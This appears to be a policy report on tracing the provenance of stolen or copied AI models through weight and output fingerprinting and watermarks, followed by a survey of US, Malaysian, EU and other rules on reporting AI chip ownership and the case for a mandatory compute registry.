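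Each block has a table of weights that takes in the signal, W_in, and another that sends it out, W_out. Thakur and Khoury multiply them to get M = W_out × W_in. Shuffling the units reorders the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out in the same way, so M doesn't change.

Training also gives these products a common pattern along the diagonal, even in unrelated models. To remove it, Thakur and Khoury calculate

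E = M − (tr(M) / d) × I,

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They then measure how similar E is in the matching blocks of the two models and average the results. A score near 1 indicates common ancestry, and a score near 0 indicates none.

They tried this on small language models with about 30 million weights each.

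| Suspect model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Quantised copy | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.980 |
| Copy with 30–70% of its weights pruned | 0.937 |
| Independently trained model | 0.003 |
| Distilled student | 0.002 |

The lowest score for any descendant was 0.855, after 70% pruning, and the highest for any other model was 0.004. But the test pairs came from only three original models.

Thakur and Khoury also compared Meta's LLaMA-2-7B with ten public models of similar design. Two fine-tuned descendants scored above 0.99, while CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on computer code, scored 0.336. The seven unrelated models scored far lower than CodeLlama, all below 0.00005 according to the paper's text, though its table lists one at 0.0004. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) likewise found that two other weight-based tests gave clearly lower scores to some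 extensively fine-tuned models.

The students scored near zero because they started from fresh weights rather than their teachers'. They were weak imitators, agreeing with their teachers only 1.4 percentage points more often than independently trained models did, but a better imitator trained from fresh weights should also go undetected. The test is therefore useful for distinguishing copying from imitation, but it can't catch a competitor who only imitates.

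The score also can't show which model came first, because comparing A with B gives the same result as comparing B with A. If two companies each fine-tuned the same public model, their models would also get a high score, though neither company had taken anything from the other. Thakur and Khoury therefore state that the test doesn't establish ownership or the direction of descent.

A determined thief may have other ways to hide where the weights came from. In an experiment on a small network, Thakur and Khoury altered the weights to bring the score down to that of an unrelated model, and the network's error rose by only 1.5%. Nobody has shown that this can be done to a large language model with so little increase in error.

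### Asking the suspect questions

A company that sells access to a stolen model is unlikely to hand over the weights, but anyone who pays can ask the model questions. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for mistakes that the suspect model shares with the original. Good models tend to choose the same right answers, so agreement on those is weak evidence of a shared origin, but agreement on an unusual wrong answer is stronger evidence.

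One test uses 40 questions selected from 3,000 multiple-choice questions. On each of the 40, the original model confidently chooses the same wrong option even when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model rarely chooses it. Testers then put the questions to the suspect model, rotating the options, and count how often its answers match the original's. A fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B matched the original on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model matched on 10.

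Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs, while the best of four earlier methods detected 19.4%. The gap was much smaller when every model received its questions in the same plain format, with Stemma detecting 89.8% and the best earlier method 81.6%. The false-alarm rate is based on only about seven of the 672 unrelated pairs. The test also assumes that the provider hasn't learned the questions and changed the model's answers.

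Newer methods may do better. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares how two models' answers change when the questions change slightly, and reports consistently better results than existing methods that also need no training.

Zhang and colleagues count distilled models as related, so a match in Stemma can mean either that the suspect model's weights came from the original or that it was trained on the original's answers.

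In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that even shared training data can make two models look related. They gave 32 models 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of France is", and recorded each model's 20 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) for each sentence. The similarity score is the number of tokens that appear on both models' lists divided by the number of different tokens across the two lists. Two lists that share 18 tokens contain 22 different tokens, so they score 18 / 22 = 0.82.

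| Pair of models | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Original and 8-bit copy | 0.92 |
| Original and 4-bit copy | 0.82–0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and its own fine-tuned version | 0.81 |
| Same training data, no shared weights (average) | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned model and its documented base (average) | 0.39 |
| No documented relationship (average) | 0.22 |

The margin between the weaker 4-bit copy and the closest pair of different models is only 0.01. That closest pair is a parent and child, so the result shows that a compressed copy is hard to tell from a close relative, but it doesn't suggest that unrelated models would be mistaken for copies. The two averages in the middle are a bigger problem for anyone alleging theft, because models with the same training data but no weights in common looked more alike on average than parent and child models did. Each of those averages covers only three pairs, though.

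Wu and colleagues also tried to identify the parents of five models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from its own model, R1. The true parent ranked first among 33 candidates for one model and second for the other four. Each model's parent and teacher came from different companies. Comparing weights should connect the models to Qwen or Llama, but would show no link to R1.

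Most of TokenPrint's figures come from a layer near the end of the model, so the investigator needs the weights. A simpler version uses only the five most likely tokens in the final output, which some commercial services reveal. This version scores a pair of models from the same family higher than a pair from different families 87% of the time.

### Marks planted before release

A developer can watermark a model by training it to give secret answers to a few private questions. The developer can later ask a suspect model those questions, but fine-tuning or pruning may have erased the answers. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tried two such watermarks on 48 derived models and got the secret answers 52.1% and 58.3% of the time. Three tests that examined the models' internals identified the right base model every time, but their task was easier because it only required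 picking the closest base from a short list.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, spread the mark across ordinary answers instead. Their method, PROSE, fine-tunes a model so that the conclusions of its answers on one subject, such as mathematics, follow private patterns in how ideas relate to one another, though the wording can vary. To test a suspect model, the developer asks it 100 new maths questions and counts the answers that fit a pattern.

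The threshold allows for answers that fit by chance. Sun and colleagues estimate from unmarked models that this happens at most 2.95% of the time. To keep the chance of wrongly accusing a whole model below 1 in 1,000, they calculate

100 × 0.0295 + √(100 / 2 × ln 1,000) ≈ 21.5,

and round up to 22. One marked model produced 98 fitting answers.

The mark survived in three models under all 19 conditions that Sun and colleagues tried, including 4-bit quantisation and pruning half the weights. It also survived fine-tuning on four datasets. Chain & Hash, an older mark, survived quantisation and pruning but disappeared after two of the four fine-tunings. None of the three unmarked models caused a false alarm, but three models are far too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000.

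Merging is another threat, because the marked model may contribute only a small part of the merged model. A good test would vary that share from 10% to 90%, as *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) does.

PROSE can also pass from teacher to student. Sun and colleagues trained students on 1,000 of a marked model's answers. The students didn't exceed the threshold of 22 fitting answers out of 100 when none of the questions were about maths, but when 50 of them (5%) were, the student gave 57. None of the five other marks they tested passed to the students.

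This helps a developer whose terms forbid distillation, but it also means that a PROSE match doesn't prove that anyone copied the weights. A company could even pick up the mark by accident, by training on a public dataset full of the marked model's answers, though fifty such answers might have much less effect in a dataset of a million than they did in one of 1,000.

### How many matches would be false?

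Suppose a developer's weights have leaked and it screens 10,000 public models, of which 20 really are descendants. Its test detects 95% of descendants and gives false alarms for 1% of other models. The expected numbers are

true matches: 20 × 0.95 = 19
false matches: 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100.

Only 19 of the 119 matches (16%) are real. If the developer sent a legal threat over every match, about five out of six would go to the wrong people.

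A match is much more convincing when the developer already has good reason to suspect the model. If the chance of descent was 50% before the test, a match raises it to about 99%. The developer should therefore treat the 119 matches as a list of models to investigate, and run a different kind of test on each. If the second test were just as accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 18 true matches and one false one would remain. Two tests based on answers probably wouldn't have independent errors, since shared training data could cause false matches in both. Comparing weights would be a better second test, and on a site where the models are free to download, the developer could do it without asking anyone for access.

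Better tests would also help, but showing that false alarms are rare takes many comparisons. To get as many true matches as false ones, the developer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.19%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 1,600 independent comparisons of unrelated models with no false alarms.

False matches also become more likely when an investigator compares one suspect model with many possible parents. With 50 unrelated candidates and a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that examines all the candidates together instead. It checks whether any candidate is closer to the suspect than chance would explain. If so, it moves the closest one to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the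 check on the rest until no remaining candidate stands out.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the list has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of including every true ancestor among the candidates. In one experiment with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 candidates on average.

The guarantee limits the risk of missing an ancestor, but the list can also include models that aren't ancestors. Even a list of all 50 candidates would satisfy the guarantee. In practice, the lists were short because true ancestors were usually much closer to the suspect than other models were. The guarantee also doesn't cover a parent that wasn't among the candidates, such as a private model that nobody outside the company could test.

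### From a match to an accusation

A strong match between two models' weights is good evidence of shared ancestry, while a match between their answers is weaker evidence because distillation or common training data might explain it. Neither kind of match shows that anyone broke the law. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that allows modified versions, so even if HonestAGI was right about Pangu, Huawei may have been required to do little more than acknowledge Alibaba.

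Suppose the developer with 12 logged copies finds that a rival's paid service shares its model's unusual mistakes. That might persuade a court to let an expert compare the weights. If the weights match, the expert should check whether both companies started from the same public model. A calculation like modelDNA's could include that public model and the developer's own as candidate sources. If nearly all of the rival's model traces to the developer's, a common starting point is no longer a good explanation for the match.

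The developer still has to show that its model came first. Hashes it gave to a third party before the rival's release would help, because they prove the files already existed. The licences would show whether the rival, or a company that supplied it, had permission to use them. If neither had permission, the access logs might identify the account that made the copy. That account could belong to an employee of the testing firm who has never dealt with the rival, and the rival may have downloaded the weights from a stranger.

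## What must owners and sellers already report?

American AI developers usually don't have to report their access logs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was the first US attempt to collect some of the information in those logs. It required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department who owned and possessed the weights and how the developers were protecting them.

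The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data centre, were networked at more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that maximum would take roughly 50,500 H100s, counting 8-bit operations.

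In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have required these reports every quarter. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalised the rule. California has since imposed a narrower duty on developers of the most advanced models, who must report unauthorised access to their weights only if it leads to death or injury.

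The main American duties now come from export controls, and they reach much smaller clusters.

### When does a customer trigger a licence?

BIS (2026) announced its current rule on 15 November 2026 and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. The rule took effect four days later, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

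A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000" TPP to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which quotes the rule, explains that "knowledge" includes being aware that such access is highly probable.

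The threshold depends on how much these restricted companies rent, not on the size of the data centre. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company and stay below the threshold, but 760 would exceed it. It takes fewer of the newer chips, and National Law Review calculates that 334 of NVIDIA's B200s or 223 of its B300s are enough. The withdrawn 2025 framework would have let a customer buy more than twice the threshold amount each year without a licence.

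It is less clear whether a data centre crosses the threshold when two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from it, so a cautious operator would add the two rentals together. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the count as covering all access by restricted companies, which would put the data centre over the threshold. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises tracking the total for each group of customers, which would leave both companies under it.

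The rule counts "linked data centers" together when they share resources and workloads over a network, so splitting chips between them doesn't lower the total. Two halls with 400 H100s each have about 12.7 million TPP if they are linked, and about 6.3 million apiece if they aren't.

A company also counts as having access to chips if a middleman uses them on its behalf. If a Thai company rents 800 H100s to train a model for a Chinese company, the rental counts as giving the Chinese company access. Holland & Knight report that the same applies if the Thai company trains its own model and then provides it to a Chinese company.

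The duty continues after delivery. Suppose an operator in Malaysia rents the invented cluster of 760 H100s to a Japanese developer, and a year later a Chinese company takes over the contract. The servers haven't moved and their owner is the same, but BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs permission from BIS. It needs this permission even if it bought the servers second-hand and played no part in exporting them. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn their customers about this requirement in advance.

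BIS also applies an older test. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send chips abroad "for" a restricted company, and BIS now says this includes chips for a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half the computing power. If a data centre rents 400 of its 600 H100s to a Chinese company, it is well below 12 million TPP, but exporters would still need a licence under this test. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) mentions a Financial Times report that NVIDIA had told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business. That limit would satisfy the older test, but not the new one at a large site, because 49% of 2,000 H100s is 980 chips, which exceed 12 million TPP.

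The one exception is for computing power used only to run commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next clip in a video app. To use it, the supplier has to file a report with BIS, which according to Katten includes the customer, the TPP provided and the checks on the customer. Systems that generate text, images or other new content don't qualify.

### Which records does this create?

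To show that it didn't know about a forbidden use, a supplier is expected to get details of how the data centre checks its own customers. These checks must cover direct and indirect ownership and control. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

This creates a record of remote access and beneficial ownership, but the supplier keeps it and has to produce it only if BIS asks, so BIS can't search all such records for a customer's name. The record is also only as reliable as the data centre's own checks. A front company like the one alleged in the Super Micro case could supply a false customer list along with its false leases.

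Lenders may also obtain some of the same information. Katten advises them to add export controls to their checks on borrowers, and to make violations a possible default on the loan. It also recommends that data centres include a right to audit in their customer contracts.

BIS receives more information directly about five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries for any use, and anyone who transfers such chips within one of them needs a licence too. The United Arab Emirates has a separate licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies. In early 2025, BIS's rules required applicants for AI chip export licences to submit a purchase order and the total TPP. BIS would generally limit the licence to the quantity ordered.

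Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need this licence, but their supplier has to report the sale. The report is due by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, it must give

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the destination and any additional end users
- the export classification, product name and product code
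- the TPP, quantity and date.

This list does not include serial numbers. If a supplier reported 95 servers a month for a year, BIS could calculate that 1,140 servers had gone to an American company's sites in Malaysia. If one of them turned up in Shanghai, BIS would need the supplier's own records to identify it.

### What does BIS find out?

The table follows a hypothetical American cloud company that installs the 95-server cluster in Malaysia, assuming that everyone obeys the rule.

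| Event | What BIS receives |
|---|---|
| A supplier sells the company 95 servers | Monthly report from the supplier |
| The company rents them all to a Japanese developer | Nothing |
| A Chinese company buys the developer | Licence application from the cloud company |
| The cloud company sells 20 servers to a Malaysian university | Licence application |
| It moves 20 servers to its other hall in Malaysia | Nothing |
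| Thieves take 20 servers | Nothing |

The third event, when the customer gets a new parent company, is the easiest for the cloud company to miss because its contract and customer stay the same.

If the cluster were in Germany, BIS wouldn't receive a monthly report for the first event either. It would hear about the cluster only if a restricted company was going to use enough of it. Even then, BIS would learn only about the shipment or the change of use, not about the site's other chips. Malaysia's government and the public don't receive any of these reports automatically, and American law generally keeps licence information confidential. A buyer of used servers therefore can't look up whether BIS has approved the seller's purchase.

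According to National Law Review, the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Texas without triggering it. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, in a notice reproduced by Justia (2024). That would have helped to identify who was renting chips in Texas, but the proposal covered customers' accounts and would not have required a count of chips.

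Ownership matters less under the Entity List, the blacklist that now includes Megaspeed. A September 2025 rule would have extended many of the list's restrictions to affiliates of the listed firms. BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and a summary accompanying PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025) gives a new date of 10 January 2027. In the meantime, a listed firm's subsidiary isn't automatically on the list, although a sale to it might still need a licence for another reason.

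### Does BIS have the power to require this?

BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. WilmerHale adds that the agency had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over such services. Congress hasn't passed it. A data centre could challenge the new rule by arguing that BIS itself thought it needed a new law.

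BIS has tied the rule to the use of exported hardware, which is a stronger legal basis than the rental service alone. The argument is strongest for new shipments, since the power to license exports is well established. It is less convincing when a foreign operator already has the servers and only its customer changes. Morrison Foerster also calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". BIS wants companies that violated the older test to disclose it voluntarily, but some may instead argue that they complied.

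Data centres that already provide a "significant" amount of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule doesn't define "significant", though A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that anything above 12 million TPP probably qualifies. According to WilmerHale, the rule also doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift. The stated penalty for continuing without a licence is "future export restrictions", which would worry operators that plan to buy more American chips much more than those that already have all they need. If most of these data centres apply, BIS will get its first list of foreign data centres with large Chinese customers.

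### The Chip Security Act

The November rule creates records about sales and customers but doesn't require anyone to check where each chip is. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act, which would add such a requirement. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, that version would have the Commerce Department require a way to verify the location of advanced chips and study further safeguards. Chip manufacturers would also have to report credible information about possible diversion. Under that requirement, NVIDIA might have had to tell BIS about the boxes it believed Megaspeed didn't want it to inspect, depending on what counts as credible.

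The Senate bill, as introduced in May 2025, went further. It would have let the Commerce Department record each covered chip's location and current end user, and require exporters to supply that information. This would have been close to a government registry of exported chips, though the department could have chosen not to create one.

By November 2026 the Senate had put the act into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed, had agreed to include it in the final version. That version would direct the Commerce Department to require a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The act was not yet law, and congressional leaders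 had not released the defence bill's final text. Congress still had to pass the bill, though it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

The word "or" matters because a location check and an inventory provide different evidence. A location check, such as timing a chip's reply, can show that a particular chip isn't in China. An inventory could be as simple as an operator's list of serial numbers, which an inspector would have to verify. The inventory option may have been included partly because the American chip industry's trade association opposed compulsory "on-chip mechanisms" (SIA, 2026). NVIDIA might be able to meet an inventory requirement with its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. Neither method would show who owns the chips unless the department asked for that too.

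Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. It had passed the Senate but not the House when Mangalorean published *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

### Malaysia asks about imports and electricity

Malaysia's permits cover high-performance American AI chips that leave or pass through the country, but the government has no comparable record of chips that stay. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would make data centres disclose how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. The government also wants to know which operators and large cloud companies are behind each site. According to The Vanguard USA, 55 of the country's 117 approved data centre projects had started operating.

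Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. Comparing imports with electricity use might expose this. Suppose a site has imported 8,000 H100s, which would need about 8 megawatts, but is drawing only 4. Half the chips may have left the country, or they may be idle or still in their boxes. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warns that differences in how much power chips use, and a lack of physical audits, could undermine the plan. An inspector with a list of serial numbers could check whether the chips were still there, but Johari didn't say whether operators would have to provide serial numbers or admit inspectors.

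The disclosure will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Malaysia therefore couldn't calculate its total AI computing power from these reports, because they would include H100s but omit uncontrolled chips.

Information about customers will be harder to collect. Johari's ministry didn't yet have details of the data centres' Chinese customers, though it planned to gather them under the new requirements. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said most operators had signed confidentiality agreements, and that companies that rent out space for other firms' servers may not know who ultimately uses the computing power.

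The case of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, shows why it matters which company has to report. Speedmatrix ran NVIDIA chips for Alibaba at a YTL group data centre in Johor, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). YTL could report the building's electricity use, and Speedmatrix could report its imports. But if only YTL had to report, it might be able to name Speedmatrix and not Alibaba.

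None of this was law by late November. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the government expects to put a data centre bill before parliament in 2027.

### Singapore, Taiwan, the EU and China

Singapore and Taiwan require permits to export strategic goods, and Taiwan's customs officers demanded one in the B300 case. A permit application lists the exporter, the goods and the stated end user. One Taiwanese company can sell a server to another without a permit, so this system gives officials no record of who holds the server until someone tries to export it.

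The European Union collects yearly reports from data centres to help save energy. A data centre must report its energy use, operator and location if its computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts, which is enough to power roughly 500 H100s. The reports don't include the number of accelerators, so a bank's data centre and an AI cluster might look much the same.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ operations. The Commission then knows who developed the model, but not which other companies have copies of its weights.

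China's industry ministry published a plan in 2025 to give computing resources standard identifiers, mainly so that customers could find and combine spare capacity. The plan does not require anyone to report who owns each chip, though officials might later use the identifiers in a register.

| Duty and status | Who reports | Trigger | Data | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Cluster holders and AI developers | 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters, 10²⁶ training operations for models | Cluster location and capacity, and who owned and possessed the weights | No longer applies |
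| US data centre licence (in force) | Supplier, or operator if the use changes | More than 12 million TPP for restricted companies | Parties, items and planned use | Data centres in the US, and those with few restricted customers |
| US customer checks (in force) | Data centre to supplier, and supplier to BIS on request | Supply of advanced chips to a foreign data centre | Customers' ownership and control | BIS doesn't automatically receive the records |
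| US licence for five countries (in force) | Supplier or seller | Export to, or transfer within, one of the five | Parties, quantity and TPP | Later rentals to unrestricted customers |
| US monthly report (in force) | Supplier | Sale in the five countries to an exempt American-owned recipient | Parties, parents, product, quantity, TPP and date | No serial numbers, and no updates on chips that stay put |
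| US recommender report (in force) | Supplier | Use of the recommender exception | Customer, TPP and checks made | Covers one kind of use |
| US Chip Security Act (not yet law on 4 December 2026) | Depends on the final text | Export of an advanced chip | Location or inventory, and signs of diversion | May not identify the owner |
| Malaysian permit (in force) | Exporter or shipper | Export or transit of American high-performance AI chips | Details of the shipment | Chips that stay in Malaysia |
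| Malaysian disclosure (planned) | Data centres | Import of GPUs under US controls | Number of GPUs, electricity use, operators and locations | Serial numbers and inspections not announced |
| Singaporean and Taiwanese permits (in force) | Exporter | Export of strategic goods | Exporter, goods and stated end user | Domestic sales |
| EU energy report (in force) | Data centre operator | At least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Operator, location and energy use | Number of accelerators |
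| EU model notice (in force) | AI developer | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Developer and model | Other holders of the weights |

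## Should registration of high-value compute be mandatory?

No current rule requires owners to register every AI chip they hold. A voluntary registry would be easier to start, but officials could infer little from a chip's absence from it. Suppose a country has a million lawful chips and 10,000 smuggled ones, and owners voluntarily register 60% of the lawful chips. Smuggled chips would then make up only about 2% of the 410,000 unregistered chips. If a legal duty led owners to register 99% of the lawful chips, only 20,000 chips would be unregistered, half of them smuggled. An inspector who found an unregistered chip would then have good reason to ask where it came from.

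### What would each proposal compel?

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, proposes a registry of AI chips that fall under US export controls and have left the United States. Exporters would need a licence, which BIS would normally grant on condition that they report the shipment. Later owners would report any chip they resold, destroyed or lost.

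Every two weeks, BIS would choose chips at random and tell their owners to mail them to a regional US trade office. If another company held the chip, the owner would have to arrange the mailing. Staff at the office would check each chip's identifier, look for signs of tampering and return the chip within a day or two. Fist and Grunewald assume that an owner would struggle to get a chip out of China or Russia before the deadline without someone noticing. In 2025 Grunewald and Fist recommended requiring notice to BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership, which they think BIS could do under its existing powers.

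In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described a broader, international registry, to which chip makers, sellers and resellers everywhere would report their transfers. They present it as an illustration rather than a recommendation, since the 19 authors disagree about which of the paper's measures, if any, would be desirable.

The research group Convergence Analysis evaluated a proposed chip registry within the US Commerce Department and summarised its findings on the Effective Altruism Forum before the 2024 US election. Makers would register high-end chips, and companies would report transfers to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The president could order BIS to create the registry, but extra funding would normally need Congress's approval.

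*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would require owners and data centre operators to register their chips and the chips' locations. A separate registry of data centres would also include sites that have no AI chips but could be converted to AI use. The paper estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of data centres use more than 1 megawatt. It says governments could set up both registries within a year if they had political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

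### Chips, clusters or megawatts

A registry of every AI chip would burden people who own only a few, so most proposals set a minimum. The CNAS plan would include any chip fast enough to fall under export controls, but might exempt purchases of eight or fewer. The draft treaty on superintelligence would require registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. A power threshold of 1 megawatt would be much higher, at about 1,000 H100s.

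As chips improve, a threshold set in H100-equivalents becomes stricter, while one set in megawatts becomes more lenient. One B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so a single server with eight B200s has about 18 H100-equivalents and exceeds the limit of 16. An owner of eight-H100 servers would need three to exceed it. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so a site that stays just below 1 megawatt can gain computing power with every upgrade and never have to register.

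A company can also stay below a threshold by dividing its chips. Suppose it owns 2,400 H100s, which need about 2.4 megawatts. If it gives 600 to each of four subsidiaries in separate buildings, each site uses about 0.6 megawatts and none has to register. The table shows how many of the 2,400 chips the company or its subsidiaries would have to register under four rules.

| Who or what must register | One site with 2,400 | Four sites with 600 each | 150 sites with 16 each |
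|---|---|---|---|
| Every controlled chip | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Sites above 1 megawatt | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Beneficial owners of more than 1,000 H100s | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |

An exemption for small purchases would weaken the first rule. The company could buy its chips in 300 orders of eight, and BIS would have to add up the orders to notice.

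The last rule works because it counts together the chips of all companies with the same beneficial owner. American export controls already look past subsidiaries to the ultimate parent. When BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, Trump administration officials disputed whether the earlier rules had ever had a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). A registration law could avoid such a dispute by stating how it treats affiliates.

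A draft US export rule from March 2026 would have added up a company's chips only within each country. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* reports that the top tier applied to clusters of 200,000 GB300 chips that a single company operated in one country, so a company with 150,000 in each of two countries would have avoided it. For small installations, the draft tried to prevent splitting by technical means. According to The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a buyer of fewer than 1,000 chips could qualify for an exemption only if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped the chips from joining a larger cluster.

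A mandatory registration law needs a separate rule for joint ventures. Suppose two companies each own half of a venture with 1,200 H100s. If the law credits each company with its share, both have 600 chips and neither reaches a registration threshold of 1,000. If it credits all 1,200 to any company that can veto how the venture uses them, both have to register. The registry then has to avoid counting the chips twice in national totals.

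A subsidiary may not know how many chips its sister companies own, so it can't always tell whether the group has reached the registration threshold. The law could make the parent company count the group's chips, but a parent that is hiding chips is unlikely to count them honestly. It would be safer for sellers to report every sale and for the registry to add them up. The threshold could then determine which owners face further requirements, such as inspections.

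Even this would miss companies with no formal connection. A buyer could pay independent firms to hold chips for it, or rent from several cloud companies at once. Ansari points out that a customer turned away by one cloud company can split its work among others.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* compares dividing chips to avoid registration with breaking up a large bank transaction to avoid a report to the government. American law makes breaking up a transaction for this purpose a crime, even if the money came from a lawful source. A registration law could similarly forbid dividing chips to avoid registration, and investigators could look for shared financing, staff or network connections.

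### Why make it compulsory?

A US registry could start with entries from two or three vendors. Convergence Analysis calculated that NVIDIA and AMD had over 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. Most other designers rented out their chips through their own cloud services instead of selling them. Reporting later transfers would involve many more companies, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that sellers and resellers of advanced chips are sophisticated enough to do it.

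The chips are also valuable enough to justify some paperwork. Drivers register cars that cost less than one H100. CNAS estimated that a full programme of registration and inspection would cost the government about $10.9 million a year for a million exported chips, or $11 per chip. With ten million chips, the cost would fall to about $1.20 per chip, because most of the money would go on staff and offices that BIS would need regardless of the number of chips.

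The rule that the last registered holder is responsible for missing chips also works only if registration is mandatory. A distributor would probably not choose to register 1,000 chips if doing so made it responsible for them.

Registration might also benefit lawful buyers. CNAS (2024) argues that the Commerce Department applies blanket export controls because neither it nor exporters can reliably tell who has the chips after export. With better records, the department could concentrate on suspicious buyers and reduce the checks on others. But a registration law wouldn't guarantee this, and the department might just add registration to the existing requirements.

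### Objections and replies

Registration and inspections would impose costs on companies that have done nothing wrong. CNAS replies that inspectors would need to check only about one chip in 2,000 each year, at about $200 each. Large data centres already have routines for replacing chips, because between 13 and 100 of every 2,000 probably fail each year. A university with nine accelerators may have no spares, though CNAS suggests that BIS could lend it a replacement.

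These figures don't include the time companies would spend preparing reports. Convergence Analysis expects little effect on innovation because registration doesn't restrict what anyone can do with a chip. That is plausible if a company can report a sale and complete it the same day. The costs would be much higher if every sale had to wait for an official's approval.

Registration could also expose commercial secrets, such as a cloud company's plans to expand. Sastry and colleagues recommend methods that protect privacy, and a law could keep entries confidential. These protections are a reasonable answer to fears about competitors, but not to foreign companies' distrust of a US government database.

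A central list of valuable chips would attract thieves and hostile states. The registry could reduce this risk by collecting less information. For inspections by mail, BIS would need the owner's contact details and the country where the chip was, but not the building. The owner could keep a record of the exact address and show it to an inspector when necessary. Large data centres are hard to hide, so this would mainly protect smaller sites and shipments.

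Critics of broad controls also worry about government overreach. In March 2026 the Commerce Department called the Biden administration's chip framework "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to The Indian Express. Saif Khan, a former national security official under Biden, made a similar complaint about the Trump administration's draft. He thought it could help prevent diversion, but he called its licence requirements overly broad and was concerned that the government meant to use them as leverage in negotiations with allies.

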